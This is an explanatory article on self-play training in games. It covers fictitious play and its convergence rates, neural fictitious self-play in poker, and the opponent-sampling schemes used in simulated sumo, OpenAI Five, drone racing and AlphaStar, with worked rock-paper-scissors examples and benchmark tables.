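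Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has the same kind of lengthening runs. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) shows that when ties are broken in a fixed order of preference, the runs last one round, then three, then five, then seven. Someone watching only the latest policy could easily mistake a long run for convergence. In the uneven game under the second rule, for example, a run of Paper around round 10,000 lasts about 400 rounds before the policy switches to Scissors.

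In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the 1/√t rate holds in every two-player zero-sum game, up to a constant that depends on the game. Robinson's argument gives a much weaker bound on the error, a multiple of t^(−1/(m + n − 2)) when the players have m and n strategies, or of t^(−1/18) when each has ten. A 2014 counterexample refuted a strong form of the conjecture, but it relied on an adversary breaking every tie in the most damaging way. Wang avoided this reliance with a game of ten strategies per player that has no ties after the first round and converges only at the rate t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that progress in one partly cancels progress in the others.

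*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) disproves the conjecture by a wide margin. For every whole number k ≥ 2, it constructs a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the error after t rounds shrinks as t^(−1/k). Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 10^k times as many rounds, which is 10,000 times as many in the game with 20 strategies per player (k = 4). So no single power of t can serve as a guarantee for all games. The proof has been verified with the proof checker Lean.

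These games were constructed to be difficult, and fictitious play converges faster in some more natural ones. Abernethy and colleagues list two families for which earlier work established Karlin's rate, under conditions on the starting moves and on ties: games with positive payoffs on the diagonal of the payoff table and zeros elsewhere, and generalized rock-paper-scissors games. It is still not known which features of a game ensure this rate. The slow convergence comes partly from moving in discrete steps. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites a result that the error falls as 1/t in an idealized version where time is continuous.

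### Games that are not zero-sum

Outside zero-sum games, the average may not converge. Shapley gave the first examples in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* in 1964. A common version is rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns one point and a loss or a draw earns nothing. The equilibrium is still to play each move a third of the time. But two players who start with different moves can end up taking turns winning long runs of rounds, with each run eventually about 1.47 times as long as the one before. The latest run then makes up nearly a third of the whole history, so the average keeps swinging. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each run is only two rounds longer than the last, so its share of the history shrinks toward zero. Berger describes the pattern in Shapley's game as a stable limit cycle, which means that small disturbances do not end it.

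Some other classes of games have guarantees, including games in which all players have the same interests. Poker with three or more players has no such guarantee, and the poker experiments below all have two players.

### Averaging policies in a sequential game

Rock-paper-scissors has three pure strategies, but a pure strategy in poker specifies an action for every hand and every sequence of bets. The number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of situations, so a program cannot keep a record of them as Brown's players did. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) showed how to run the same procedure on ordinary policies, which store one set of action probabilities per situation.

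The difficulty is in the averaging. Suppose one policy always bets and then folds if the opponent raises, while another bets only a tenth of the time and then always calls a raise. Drawing one of the two at random before each hand gives an average policy. It might seem to fold half the time when it faces a raise, but a player who has bet and now faces a raise is ten times as likely to be using the first policy. The average therefore folds 91% of the time. In general, if the average gives policies 1 and 2 the weights λ₁ and λ₂, its probability of action a in situation s is proportional to

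λ₁x₁(s)π₁(s, a) + λ₂x₂(s)π₂(s, a),

where π is a policy's probability of choosing the action, and x(s) is the probability that its own earlier choices lead to s.

A *full-width* version of this formula visits every situation in every round. It reproduces fictitious play exactly, so Robinson's guarantee applies, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of situations, not exponentially. For games too large to visit in full, Heinrich and colleagues proposed *fictitious self-play*, which learns from sampled games. It uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response to the opponents' average policy, and supervised learning to find the player's own average policy by training a program to imitate the player's past responses. Sampling whole games applies the formula's weights automatically, because a policy that reaches a situation more often also contributes more examples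 from it.

### Two networks and two memories

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced *neural fictitious self-play* (NFSP), a version of fictitious self-play in which each player has two networks. The first acts as an approximate best response by estimating the value of every available action and nearly always picking the highest. The second is the player's average policy.

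The two networks learn from separate memories. The first holds the most recent steps of play with their rewards, 200,000 of them in the experiments on a small poker game, and new steps replace the oldest. The second holds two million examples of the player's own best-response behavior, drawn from its whole history by *reservoir sampling*. Once a memory of size K is full, the nth example enters with probability K/n and replaces a random older one, so every example so far has the same chance of being in the memory. After 20 million examples, that chance is 10%. NFSP therefore gives equal weight to all of the player's past best-response behavior without storing any old networks.

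At the start of each game, a player uses its best response with a probability set by the *mixing parameter*, here 0.1, and its average policy otherwise. If both players always used their average policies, neither would produce the best-response examples that the second memory needs. Always using their best responses would return them to training against the latest opponent. At 0.1, each learner mostly faces its opponent's average policy. The small share of best responses also shifts the opponent in the direction its average is moving, which can make fictitious play more stable.

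Heinrich and Silver tested these choices by changing them one at a time. With a mixing parameter of 0.5, the program stopped improving early. When the second memory kept only recent examples, training diverged. They also set the parameter to 1, which leaves an ordinary value-learning program playing against its latest version, and trained a second network to record its average strategy. That average did not approach equilibrium either, because averaging helps only if the learner has been responding to the average.

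Real learners also find only approximate best responses. Heinrich and Silver cite a generalization of fictitious play that tolerates this and has similar convergence guarantees, but it requires the errors to shrink to zero over time, and nobody can check that for a neural network in a large game. They tested the full-width method with random errors added to the responses. Larger errors gave worse results, but exploitability kept falling at every error level they tried. Random errors are probably easier to tolerate than consistent ones. A learner that consistently overlooks one strong reply, as KataGo's training overlooked the capture of ring-shaped groups, never adapts to that reply, and its average policy remains vulnerable to it.

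### The poker results of 2016

The small poker game was Leduc hold'em, which has six cards, two betting rounds and at most two raises per round. NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, which the full-width method typically reaches after about 1,000 rounds. For comparison, *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) reports an exploitability of 2.37 for uniformly random play in Leduc. NFSP's result is fairly direct evidence that its average policy approached an equilibrium, because Leduc is small enough to calculate the best response exactly.

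Limit Texas hold'em, a game that people play for money, was too large for Heinrich and Silver to do the same. They played NFSP against the top three programs from a 2014 computer poker competition and measured results in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the game's two forced bets, per hand. NFSP lost to all three:

| Opponent | NFSP's result per hand |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
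| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale, and expert humans win 40 to 60 at high-stakes online tables. The program's results were strong in 2016 for one that started with no knowledge of poker strategy, although a different method had essentially solved the game in 2015.

The figures, however, are for what Heinrich and Silver call the *greedy-average* strategy, which always takes the average policy's most probable action. Against SmooCT during training, this strategy lost about 20 per hand, while the average policy lost about 50. But the greedy strategy lacks the randomization that the theorem depends on. In uneven rock-paper-scissors, for example, the greedy version of the equilibrium mixture is pure Paper. So the hold'em experiment shows that NFSP could produce a competitive player, but it is not evidence that the player was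 hard to exploit.

### Fictitious play in recent benchmarks

Researchers can now measure exploitability in much larger games than Leduc. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) presents software that computes exact exploitability for five games with millions of situations each, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to take an occupied cell loses the turn.

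They first ran exact methods without neural networks, which separates the slowness of fictitious play from any errors in learning. The comparison was with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the standard method for solving poker, which adjusts the policy in each situation according to how much better other actions would have done. Exploitability after 512 rounds, on a scale where 1 means losing every game to a best response, was:

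| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

Discounted CFR gives less weight to early rounds. Fictitious play performs comparably only in plain Dark Hex, where the first player has a fixed plan that always wins and so does not need to randomize. In the other three games, it is about 6 to 18 times as exploitable as plain CFR. CFR's guarantee also applies to an average rather than to the last policy, so averaging alone cannot explain the difference.

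Rudolph and colleagues then compared seven neural methods over about 7,000 training runs. NFSP matched the best methods in a few cases but usually did worse. The best were PPO, a related method called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. These are general-purpose *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly toward actions that earned more. All three played against the current policy, which is supposed to cause cycling. But they used a bonus for randomness several times larger than usual, which has much the same effect as DeepNash's penalty with a uniform reference policy.

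The comparison has limits. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original version of NFSP, and they stopped each run at 10 million steps, although they noted that preliminary runs of all the methods were still improving at that point. They set out to show that the simpler methods are at least as good, though they published every run. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) adds that the five games require little or no exploration, so the ranking may not carry over to games with long delays before any reward.

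NFSP's older learning algorithm could explain part of its deficit, but probably not all of it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, used the newer PPO to train NFSP's best responses and compared it with their own method, which is closely related to DeepNash's. Their method beat NFSP by an average of 0.119 points per game at liar's dice, 0.163 at two-player no-limit hold'em and 0.174 at Battleship. NFSP also often converged more slowly in the smaller games where they could compute exploitability. Like Rudolph and colleagues, they were promoting a rival method, but the two teams used different code and got similar rankings.

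By 2026 NFSP had become a baseline for newer methods, though not every team still included it. Reddi and colleagues use it as the standard baseline for most of the games in their new collection. On mid-sized games, Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, compare their method only with tuned policy gradient methods, not with any form of fictitious play.

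## Mixing the latest opponent with older ones: simulated sumo and OpenAI Five

Fictitious play gives a learner's earliest policies as much weight as its latest one. This helps the average converge, but late in training the learner spends many of its games beating opponents it mastered long ago. Many systems therefore play recent versions most of the time and older ones occasionally.

### Memory length in simulated sumo

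In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) tested how far back in training to sample opponents from. In their simulated sumo matches, two humanoids or two four-legged "ants" tried to knock each other down or push each other out of a round ring. A number δ between 0 and 1 set the oldest opponent allowed. At iteration v of training, the learner met a version drawn uniformly from those between iterations δv and v. With δ = 1 it always met the latest version, with δ = 0.5 it could meet any version from the more recent half of training, and with δ = 0 it could meet any version at all.

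For each body, Bansal and colleagues trained four agents, each with a different value of δ, and played them against one another. They compared agents that had trained for the same length of time, at 30 points late in training, with 800 matches per comparison. The table gives each agent's average against the other three. The remaining matches had no winner.

| Opponents during training | Humanoid: wins | Humanoid: losses | Ant: wins | Ant: losses |
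|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Most recent half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against the latest version produced the fewest wins for both bodies. Sampling opponents from the whole history worked best for the ant, while sampling from the most recent half worked best for the humanoid by a wide margin. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the bodies differ because an untrained ant is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring, but an untrained humanoid can't stand up and loses within a few steps, so the learner gains little from playing it.

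The evidence against training on the latest version is weaker than the ranking suggests. Among the ants, this setting was only two points behind the two middle settings. The humanoid trained against its whole history beat the one trained against the latest version by 55% to 37% in their direct matches, but lost slightly more often overall. Each setting had only one agent, so some of these gaps may come from chance, particularly since Bansal and colleagues found that different random starts led to different fighting styles.

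They also describe a problem with training against the latest opponent that is unrelated to cycles. In a race between two ants that learned separately, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered, presumably because it almost never won and had little to learn from. Training against randomly chosen old versions kept the contest closer. This problem cannot arise when both sides use the same network, because a copy is always equally strong.

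The sumo table shows who beats whom among four agents, but it does not measure exploitability. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) tested this with agents that Bansal's team had released, which had trained against random old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Although training against random old opponents had made the agents better than the alternatives in the table, opponents trained specifically against the frozen agents still found weaknesses.

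### What a limited memory misses

Uneven rock-paper-scissors shows what a learner loses by forgetting its older policies. Suppose the learner plays a best response to an equal mixture of its last two policies and breaks ties in favor of Rock.

| Last two policies | Best response | Its average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, Rock | Paper | 75% |
| Rock, Paper | Paper | 62.5% |
| Paper, Paper | Scissors | 75% |
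| Paper, Scissors | Rock (tied with Scissors) | 62.5% |
| Scissors, Rock | Rock | 75% |

The learner then repeats Paper, Paper, Scissors, Rock, Rock forever. Its average policy plays Rock and Paper 40% of the time each and Scissors 20%, and loses 55% of its games to an opponent who always plays Paper. With a memory of one, the average policy loses 58.3% of its games to an opponent who always plays Rock, so remembering a second policy helps a little. This improvement depends on how the learner breaks the tie in the fourth row. If it chooses Scissors instead of Rock there, it plays each move twice in turn, and its average policy is as exploitable as with a memory of one.

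A longer memory does not solve the problem if its length is fixed. If the learner breaks every tie in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors, a memory of four gives 55% again. Some move wins at least 53.1% of games against the average, however long the fixed memory is. Full fictitious play can do better because its memory keeps growing, so each new policy changes the mixture less than the one before.

The sumo rule with δ = 0.5 falls between these cases, because its pool of opponents grows with the history but always leaves out the oldest half. If we work through the same game with a long history, we find that each full loop of Paper, Scissors and Rock takes about 3.4 times as long as the previous one. The latest run of a single move always makes up a large part of the record, so even the average over all of training never settles. This fits the experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which the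 half-history learner lost to checkpoints just beyond its cut-off.

Hernandez and colleagues point out that if every checkpoint is kept, uniform sampling picks the earliest ones most often over a whole run, because they are available for longest. If the pool gains one checkpoint per game, then in 1,000 games the learner can expect to meet the 10th checkpoint about 4.7 times and the 500th about 0.7 times. The researchers tried to correct this with weights that fall with the square of a checkpoint's age, but the learner then went back to cycling. A bias toward recent opponents also caused a problem in *ShuttleArena* (2026), a simulated badminton game, where progress tended to level off after about three million steps. The developers switched to drawing most opponents from further back.

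Forgetting can also keep a learner from finding a better strategy. Suppose the game had a fourth move, Hammer, that wins 60% of games against each of the other three. The equilibrium would then be to play Hammer every time. But a learner with a memory of one or two never chooses it, because every best response in the table above scores more than 60%, so the learner keeps cycling through the other three moves. Against a pool with one each of Rock, Paper and Scissors, Hammer has the best average, 60%, just ahead of Rock's 58.3%.

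### How large the pool has to be

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, turn this idea into a theorem. They divide a game's strategies into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, while strategies within a layer may beat one another in cycles. In the example, Hammer forms the top layer and the other three moves form the bottom one.

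Czarnecki and colleagues' training procedure keeps a pool of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a strategy that beats every current member. If the pool contains Rock, Paper and Scissors, only Hammer qualifies, so the learner must move up. Paper also qualifies if the pool contains only Rock, so the learner may stay in the cycle. They prove that the procedure reaches the top if the pool is at least as large as the layer it has to get through. If the layers widen further up, the pool must be at least as large as the widest one.

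No practical pool could meet this condition for every strategy in a large game. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, but nobody trying to win would use them. Each one uses its early moves to send a code number, reads the opponent's number, and then deliberately wins or loses according to a list. Czarnecki and colleagues conjecture that the layers are widest among mediocre strategies and narrow toward the top, which gives the spinning-top shape in their paper's title. If they are right, a program that starts out reasonably strong, because it searches ahead or has learned from human games, could manage with a smaller pool.

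To test this, they sampled about 1,000 programs of varying strength for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. They started with a pool of the weakest programs and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest program that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled. Larger ones improved before getting stuck in cycles of stronger programs. Above some critical size, pools reached the best program in almost every game. In a purely transitive game, a pool of one was enough. In the Disc game, a continuous version of rock-paper-scissors, no pool was large enough because there was no higher layer to reach.

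Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, repeated the exercise with data from over a billion human games and found that a pool of 50 strategies was enough. Their "strategies" are groups of players with similar ratings, so the pool contains 50 rating groups rather than 50 ways of playing chess. They also note that a pool large enough to cover one cluster of strategies may not cover the next.

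Both experiments support having a pool that covers the cycles at the learner's current level, but neither gives an engineer a number to use. Finding the true width of a layer would require searching the whole game, which would also solve it. Where cycles don't interfere, plain self-play can work best. *GARIP* (2026) tested a penalty toward a moving reference policy, broadly similar to DeepNash's, in six games. Plain self-play settled by itself in only one of them, a small version of shogi, where it was also the hardest method to exploit. A newly trained opponent won only 25% of games against it.

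### How OpenAI Five chose its opponents

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base over about 45 minutes. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. The program controlled each of its five heroes with a separate copy of the same network, and supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes. It trained from June 2018 to April 2019.

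Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the latest network played itself in 80% of training games and an older version in the other 20%. They included the older versions to prevent *strategy collapse*, in which an agent learns only the narrow set of strategies that beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle others.

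The system did not choose the older versions uniformly. Each version i in the pool had a quality score qᵢ, and the chance of drawing it was proportional to e^(qᵢ), a formula known as a *softmax*. A version whose score was one point higher was therefore about 2.7 times as likely to play. Every ten iterations, the current network joined the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. When the learner lost to an old version, nothing changed. When it won, the old version's score fell:

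qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01/(N pᵢ),

where N is the number of versions in the pool and pᵢ is the probability of drawing version i.

The division by pᵢ looks odd at first, because it makes the fall largest for the versions that play least. But those versions also have fewer chances to lose, and the two effects cancel. In any one game against the pool, the system draws version i with probability pᵢ. If the learner beats that version with probability wᵢ, the expected fall in its score is

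pᵢ × wᵢ × 0.01/(N pᵢ) = 0.01 wᵢ/N.

The expected fall in a version's score therefore depends on the learner's win rate against it, not on how often they meet. Suppose the pool has 100 versions, and the learner beats one of them 90% of the time and another 50%. If those win rates stay the same, after 100,000 games against the pool the first version's score will have fallen by about 9 and the second's by about 5. If their scores started equal, the harder opponent is now e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to be drawn as the easier one. A version that isn't drawn keeps its score while the others fall, so its chance of being drawn gradually recovers.

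This rule is very close to a *multiplicative-weights* method, which chooses among several options and, after each round, shrinks the weight of each option by a factor that depends on how badly it did. Here the options are old versions of the learner, and an imagined adversary picks which one the learner faces. The adversary does badly whenever the learner wins, so over time it concentrates on the versions that are hardest for the learner to beat. The comparison follows from the formula Berner and colleagues give, though they do not describe their rule this way.

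If an adversary uses multiplicative weights to choose from a fixed list of opponents, and the learner always best-responds to the adversary's current mixture, the learner's average policy comes close to the best possible worst-case result against that list. This guarantee does not establish that OpenAI Five approximated a max-min strategy, even against its own past versions.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over

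The adversary controlled only a fifth of the games. In uneven rock-paper-scissors, that share is too small to stop a best-responding learner from cycling. Suppose the latest policy plays Rock and the adversary always sends Scissors, the worst choice for Paper. Paper then scores 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%, which is still more than Rock's 60%. The adversary can't stop the other two steps of the cycle either. In this game, it can break the cycle only if the latest policy takes no more than 75% of the games. The threshold would be different in Dota 2, and OpenAI Five learned by small steps instead of full best responses, but a split of this kind does not by itself rule out cycling.

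The pool also kept growing. Each new opponent started with the top score, whether or not it was hard to beat, and scores changed more slowly as N grew. The learner's win rates were changing too, so a score partly reflected weaknesses that the learner had since corrected.

Finally, OpenAI kept the last policy, but the guarantee applies to the average policy. Berner and colleagues note this difference when they compare their method with fictitious play. Even without these three departures, the guarantee would cover only opponents in the pool and mixtures of them. The project's stated goal was to beat professional human players, but the training pool included no humans.

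Later systems also mix the latest opponent with older ones. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, uses the same 80/20 split for one of its training methods but limits the pool to a fixed number of checkpoints. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* gives the latest checkpoint a set probability and divides the rest equally among older ones. Raising that probability increases pressure from the current opponent but reduces the variety of opponents.

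### What the Dota results show

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. According to OpenAI (2019), it was the first program to beat the world champions of an esport. Irpan (2019), in *openai finals*, pointed out that one ranking placed OG about eleventh at the time, but he doubted that this mattered because the program had already beaten other professional teams. The match is good evidence of strength against top human players but little evidence about exploitability, because two games give a team almost no chance to find a weakness and use it again.

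Berner and colleagues then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, partly to find out whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Its 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes before play had properly begun. Without those games, its win rate is still 99.0%.

The 42 losses are more informative about the worst case. They came from 29 teams, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of those games. Three others won three games in a row. Luck cannot explain this, because a team with the average 0.6% chance of winning would need about 1,700 games to win ten, far more than anyone could play in four days. The team with ten wins was either much stronger than most or had found something that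 worked repeatedly. Czarnecki and colleagues favor the second explanation for at least some of the losses, since they cite human exploits of OpenAI Five as a known problem.

The public games are therefore close to a max-avg test in which the mixture of opponents is whoever turned up to play. They are a much weaker test of the worst case, because the teams had only a few days and could not run the network privately. The adversary that beat KataGo, by contrast, trained against a frozen copy for as long as its makers wanted.

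The strongest evidence on exploitability came from OpenAI's follow-up. The developers had changed the network and the game's rules about every two weeks during the original training run. In May and June 2019 they trained a second agent, Rerun, using the final network and rules from the start. Rerun needed about a fifth of the original run's computing power and eventually won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

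If the two agents share the sides and heroes equally, the same calculation as for KataGo gives OpenAI Five an exploitability of at least 48 points out of 50. OpenAI Five was therefore far from an equilibrium, even though it beat the world champions.

By this measure OpenAI Five was about as exploitable as KataGo, but only KataGo's losses reveal a cycle, because amateurs can beat the adversary that beat it. Rerun trained in the ordinary way and never practiced specifically against OpenAI Five. It may simply have been better at Dota 2, and a much better player can win 98% of games even when a single rating per player explains every result. Finding a cycle would require a third player who beats Rerun and loses to OpenAI Five. Players at the public event never faced Rerun, because the event ended four weeks before its training began.

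OpenAI's progress charts cannot settle the question either. They show a skill rating based on games against 83 reference agents, most of them past versions of OpenAI Five. Like AlphaGo Zero's Elo ratings, this rating would hide any cycle. The opponent scores are slightly more informative. Early in training, old versions quickly became unlikely opponents, which means the learner was beating them reliably, as expected in a mostly transitive phase. Later, the distribution spread over many more past versions. Berner and colleagues read this as a sign that progress had slowed, since an agent that improves slowly stays close in strength to its past versions. A cycle could also keep some old versions competitive, and the distribution alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

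None of these results shows how much the 20% of older opponents contributed. Berner and colleagues say the cost of experiments kept them from testing many details of the system, even some large ones, and their description of the opponent rule includes no run with a different split. Variety also came from randomizing the heroes on each team, their starting strength and the items they bought, which put the learner in unfamiliar situations even when it was playing itself.

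### Older selves and outsiders in drone racing

A system for racing small drones gives much more weight to older opponents. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulated four-drone races. Its opponents came from its own checkpoints with 75% probability, and otherwise from a fixed set of 20 other policies. Four of these had learned to fly fast without seeing any opponents, and sixteen came from four agents that had learned together.

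Among the learner's own checkpoints, the kth oldest had a weight of k^0.9, which favors recent versions only mildly. By the end of training there were about 55 checkpoints. The newer half accounted for about three quarters of the draws, but the latest accounted for only about 3%, compared with 80% for the current version in OpenAI Five.

Geles and colleagues also trained a policy only against its own checkpoints. In 64,000 simulated races against varied opponents, that policy completed about 80% of the course on average, with a lap time of 5.06 seconds. The policy also trained against the outsiders completed more of the course and was faster, at 4.96 seconds. Policies trained without opponents were fastest, at 4.93 seconds, but usually crashed before finishing.

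The comparison somewhat favors the mixed pool, because the test races included the same types of policy as the fixed set, and a learner should do better against types it has practiced against. In a fairer test, each policy raced copies of itself. With four drones, the number used in training, both policies completed about 90% of the course. With more drones, the policy trained with the mixed pool did better, though it completed only 56% with eight. A plausible reason for its advantage is that a learner's earlier versions cover only the styles it has passed through itself, and perhaps none of them flew as recklessly as a drone that cannot see the others.

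The four agents that had learned together show the opposite problem. They avoided one another almost perfectly by settling on different lines around the course, but when each raced copies of itself, the completion rate fell to about 60%, because each had learned to fit in with three particular partners. Bansal and colleagues had similarly found in simulation that long training made agents good against their usual opponents but not against those from other training runs. To fix this, they trained three policies together and drew opponents from the current and past versions of all three, which helped the humanoid wrestlers but made little difference to the ants.

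The racing policy is not an approximate equilibrium in the sense used for poker, because the races have four competitors and the reward is not zero-sum. A drone earns most of its reward by making progress around the course, with a much smaller bonus for its rank and penalties for flying too close to others or crashing. A collision between two drones leaves both worse off. As in Big 2, even an exact equilibrium would therefore not guarantee a fixed result.

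The policy is better understood as an approximate best response to a chosen mixture of opponents. It also did well against an opponent outside that mixture. In five real one-on-one races against a five-time Swiss champion, it finished every time, while the champion completed 53% of the course on average. But the champion was trying to win, so the races did not test the policy against an opponent searching for a flight path that would make it crash.

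## Favouring the hardest opponents: AlphaStar's prioritized sampling

OpenAI Five's rule shifted games away from old versions that the learner could already beat. DeepMind's AlphaStar did this more directly with *prioritized fictitious self-play* (PFSP), which computes the probability of playing each past opponent from the learner's current win rate against it.

AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, with only a partial view of what the other is doing. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) reports that AlphaStar's final version ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Vinyals and colleagues describe the game as full of strategies that beat one another in cycles, and worried that an agent with a good average win rate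 might still be easy to exploit.

### Two ways to weight opponents

If the learner beats opponent B with probability x_B, PFSP draws B with probability

f(x_B) / (f(x_A) + f(x_B) + f(x_C) + …),

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents. The weighting function f determines which opponents the rule prefers. AlphaStar's default was

f(x) = (1 − x)^p,

where p is a positive exponent. This gives the most weight to the opponents that beat the learner most often, and none to an opponent that always loses. The alternative was

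f(x) = x(1 − x),

which is largest at a 50% win rate and falls to zero at both ends. Suppose the pool has three opponents, and the learner beats them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It then meets them in these proportions:

| Rule | Opponent beaten 90% | Opponent beaten 50% | Opponent beaten 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)^p with p = 1 | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| (1 − x)^p with p = 2 | 1% | 28% | 71% |
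| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

Vinyals and colleagues interpret the first weighting as a smooth approximation of max-min, and say that uniform sampling imposes max-avg. They were concerned about strong but rare counter-strategies, which barely affect an average. If the learner beats 99 opponents 90% of the time and one only 10%, uniform sampling gives the difficult opponent 1% of the games. With p = 2, PFSP gives it 45%.

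A short calculation makes this interpretation more precise. The slope of (1 − x)^(p+1) is −(p + 1)(1 − x)^p, which is the PFSP weight times a constant. So a learner that takes small steps against PFSP opponents moves in the same direction as one that is trying to minimize

(1 − x₁)^(p+1) + (1 − x₂)^(p+1) + …,

the sum of its loss rates, each raised to the power p + 1. With p = 0 this is the plain sum, and minimizing it is the same as maximizing the average win rate. As p grows, the largest loss rate dominates the sum, and the learner increasingly cares only about its worst opponent. For any p in between, the target is a compromise between max-avg and max-min.

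### What the compromise looks like

In uneven rock-paper-scissors, if the pool holds one copy of each pure strategy and the learner can play mixed strategies, uniform sampling again leads the learner to play only Rock.

Under PFSP, a learner that plays only Rock soon stops meeting Scissors, because it always wins those games. It mostly meets Paper, so it begins to play more Paper. It then loses more often to Scissors, so PFSP starts selecting Scissors again. The *stationary point* is the mixture at which no change would improve the learner's result against the opponents it is currently meeting.

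For p = 2, we can find it from the learner's loss rates against Rock, Paper and Scissors, written L_R, L_P and L_S:

1. The learner is willing to mix all three moves only if they tie, which happens only when it meets Rock, Paper and Scissors in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1.
2. Paper's weight must therefore be twice each of the others, so L_P² = 2L_R² = 2L_S², which means that L_R = L_S and L_P = √2 L_R.
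3. Opponents in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1 beat any strategy exactly half the time, so L_R + 2L_P + L_S = 2.
4. Substituting gives L_R = L_S = 1/(1 + √2) = 41.4% and L_P = 58.6%.
5. The losses to Rock and Scissors are equal only if the learner plays Paper half the time. It then loses to Paper 58.6% of the time if it plays Rock with probability 0.42 and Scissors with probability 0.08.

The same method works for p = 4. For p = 1 it would give Scissors a negative probability, so the learner mixes only the other two.

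| Opponent rule | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Games lost to Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| PFSP, p = 1 | 55% | 45% | 0% | 63.6% |
| PFSP, p = 2 | 42% | 50% | 8% | 58.6% |
| PFSP, p = 4 | 34% | 50% | 16% | 54.3% |
| PFSP as p grows without limit | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Paper is the worst opponent in every row except the last, where all three tie. The interpretation of Vinyals and colleagues therefore holds only approximately in this game. With p = 2, PFSP removes about two thirds of pure Rock's exploitability. Playing each move a third of the time is still slightly less exploitable, losing 58.3% of games to its worst opponent.

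The exact equilibrium is not a stationary point for any finite p. A learner that plays it wins half its games against every opponent, so all three weights are equal. PFSP then samples uniformly, and Rock is again the best response.

PFSP also makes the learner less sensitive to duplicates in the pool. With one Rock, three Papers and one Scissors, uniform sampling leads to pure Scissors, which loses every game to Rock. With p = 2, the learner settles on a mixture that loses no more than 55% of its games against any move. The extra Papers still pull it toward Scissors, but PFSP samples them less often as the learner's win rate against them rises.

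No weighting can make up for an opponent that is missing from the pool. If the pool contains only Rock and Paper, PFSP with p = 2 leads the learner to play Paper 74% of the time and Scissors 26%. That mixture loses 74% of its games against Scissors.

### Reaching the stationary point

Training could settle at the stationary point, but it need not. With a fixed pool, exact win rates and small steps, the learner in this example reaches it because the sum it minimizes has a single lowest point. A learner that jumps to a full best response does not reach it, and with p = 2 it alternates between Rock and Paper forever. AlphaStar also had a growing pool and changing win rates, which cause the same difficulties as in OpenAI Five.

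AlphaStar also combined PFSP with ordinary self-play. Its main agents, which were meant to be strong in general, played half their games against opponents that PFSP drew from all past players, and at least 35% against current main agents. Most of the remaining games were against opponents that exposed a weakness, including exploiters, which were trained to find such weaknesses.

Adding self-play can change where the learner settles. In uneven rock-paper-scissors, if the learner plays half its games against its current policy and half against PFSP opponents with p = 2, the stationary point moves to about 26% Rock, 61% Paper and 13% Scissors. This mix loses 53.4% of its games against Paper, instead of 58.6%. Self-play helps because a learner that plays too much Rock faces an opponent that does the same, which makes Paper more attractive.

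### Similar opponents as a curriculum

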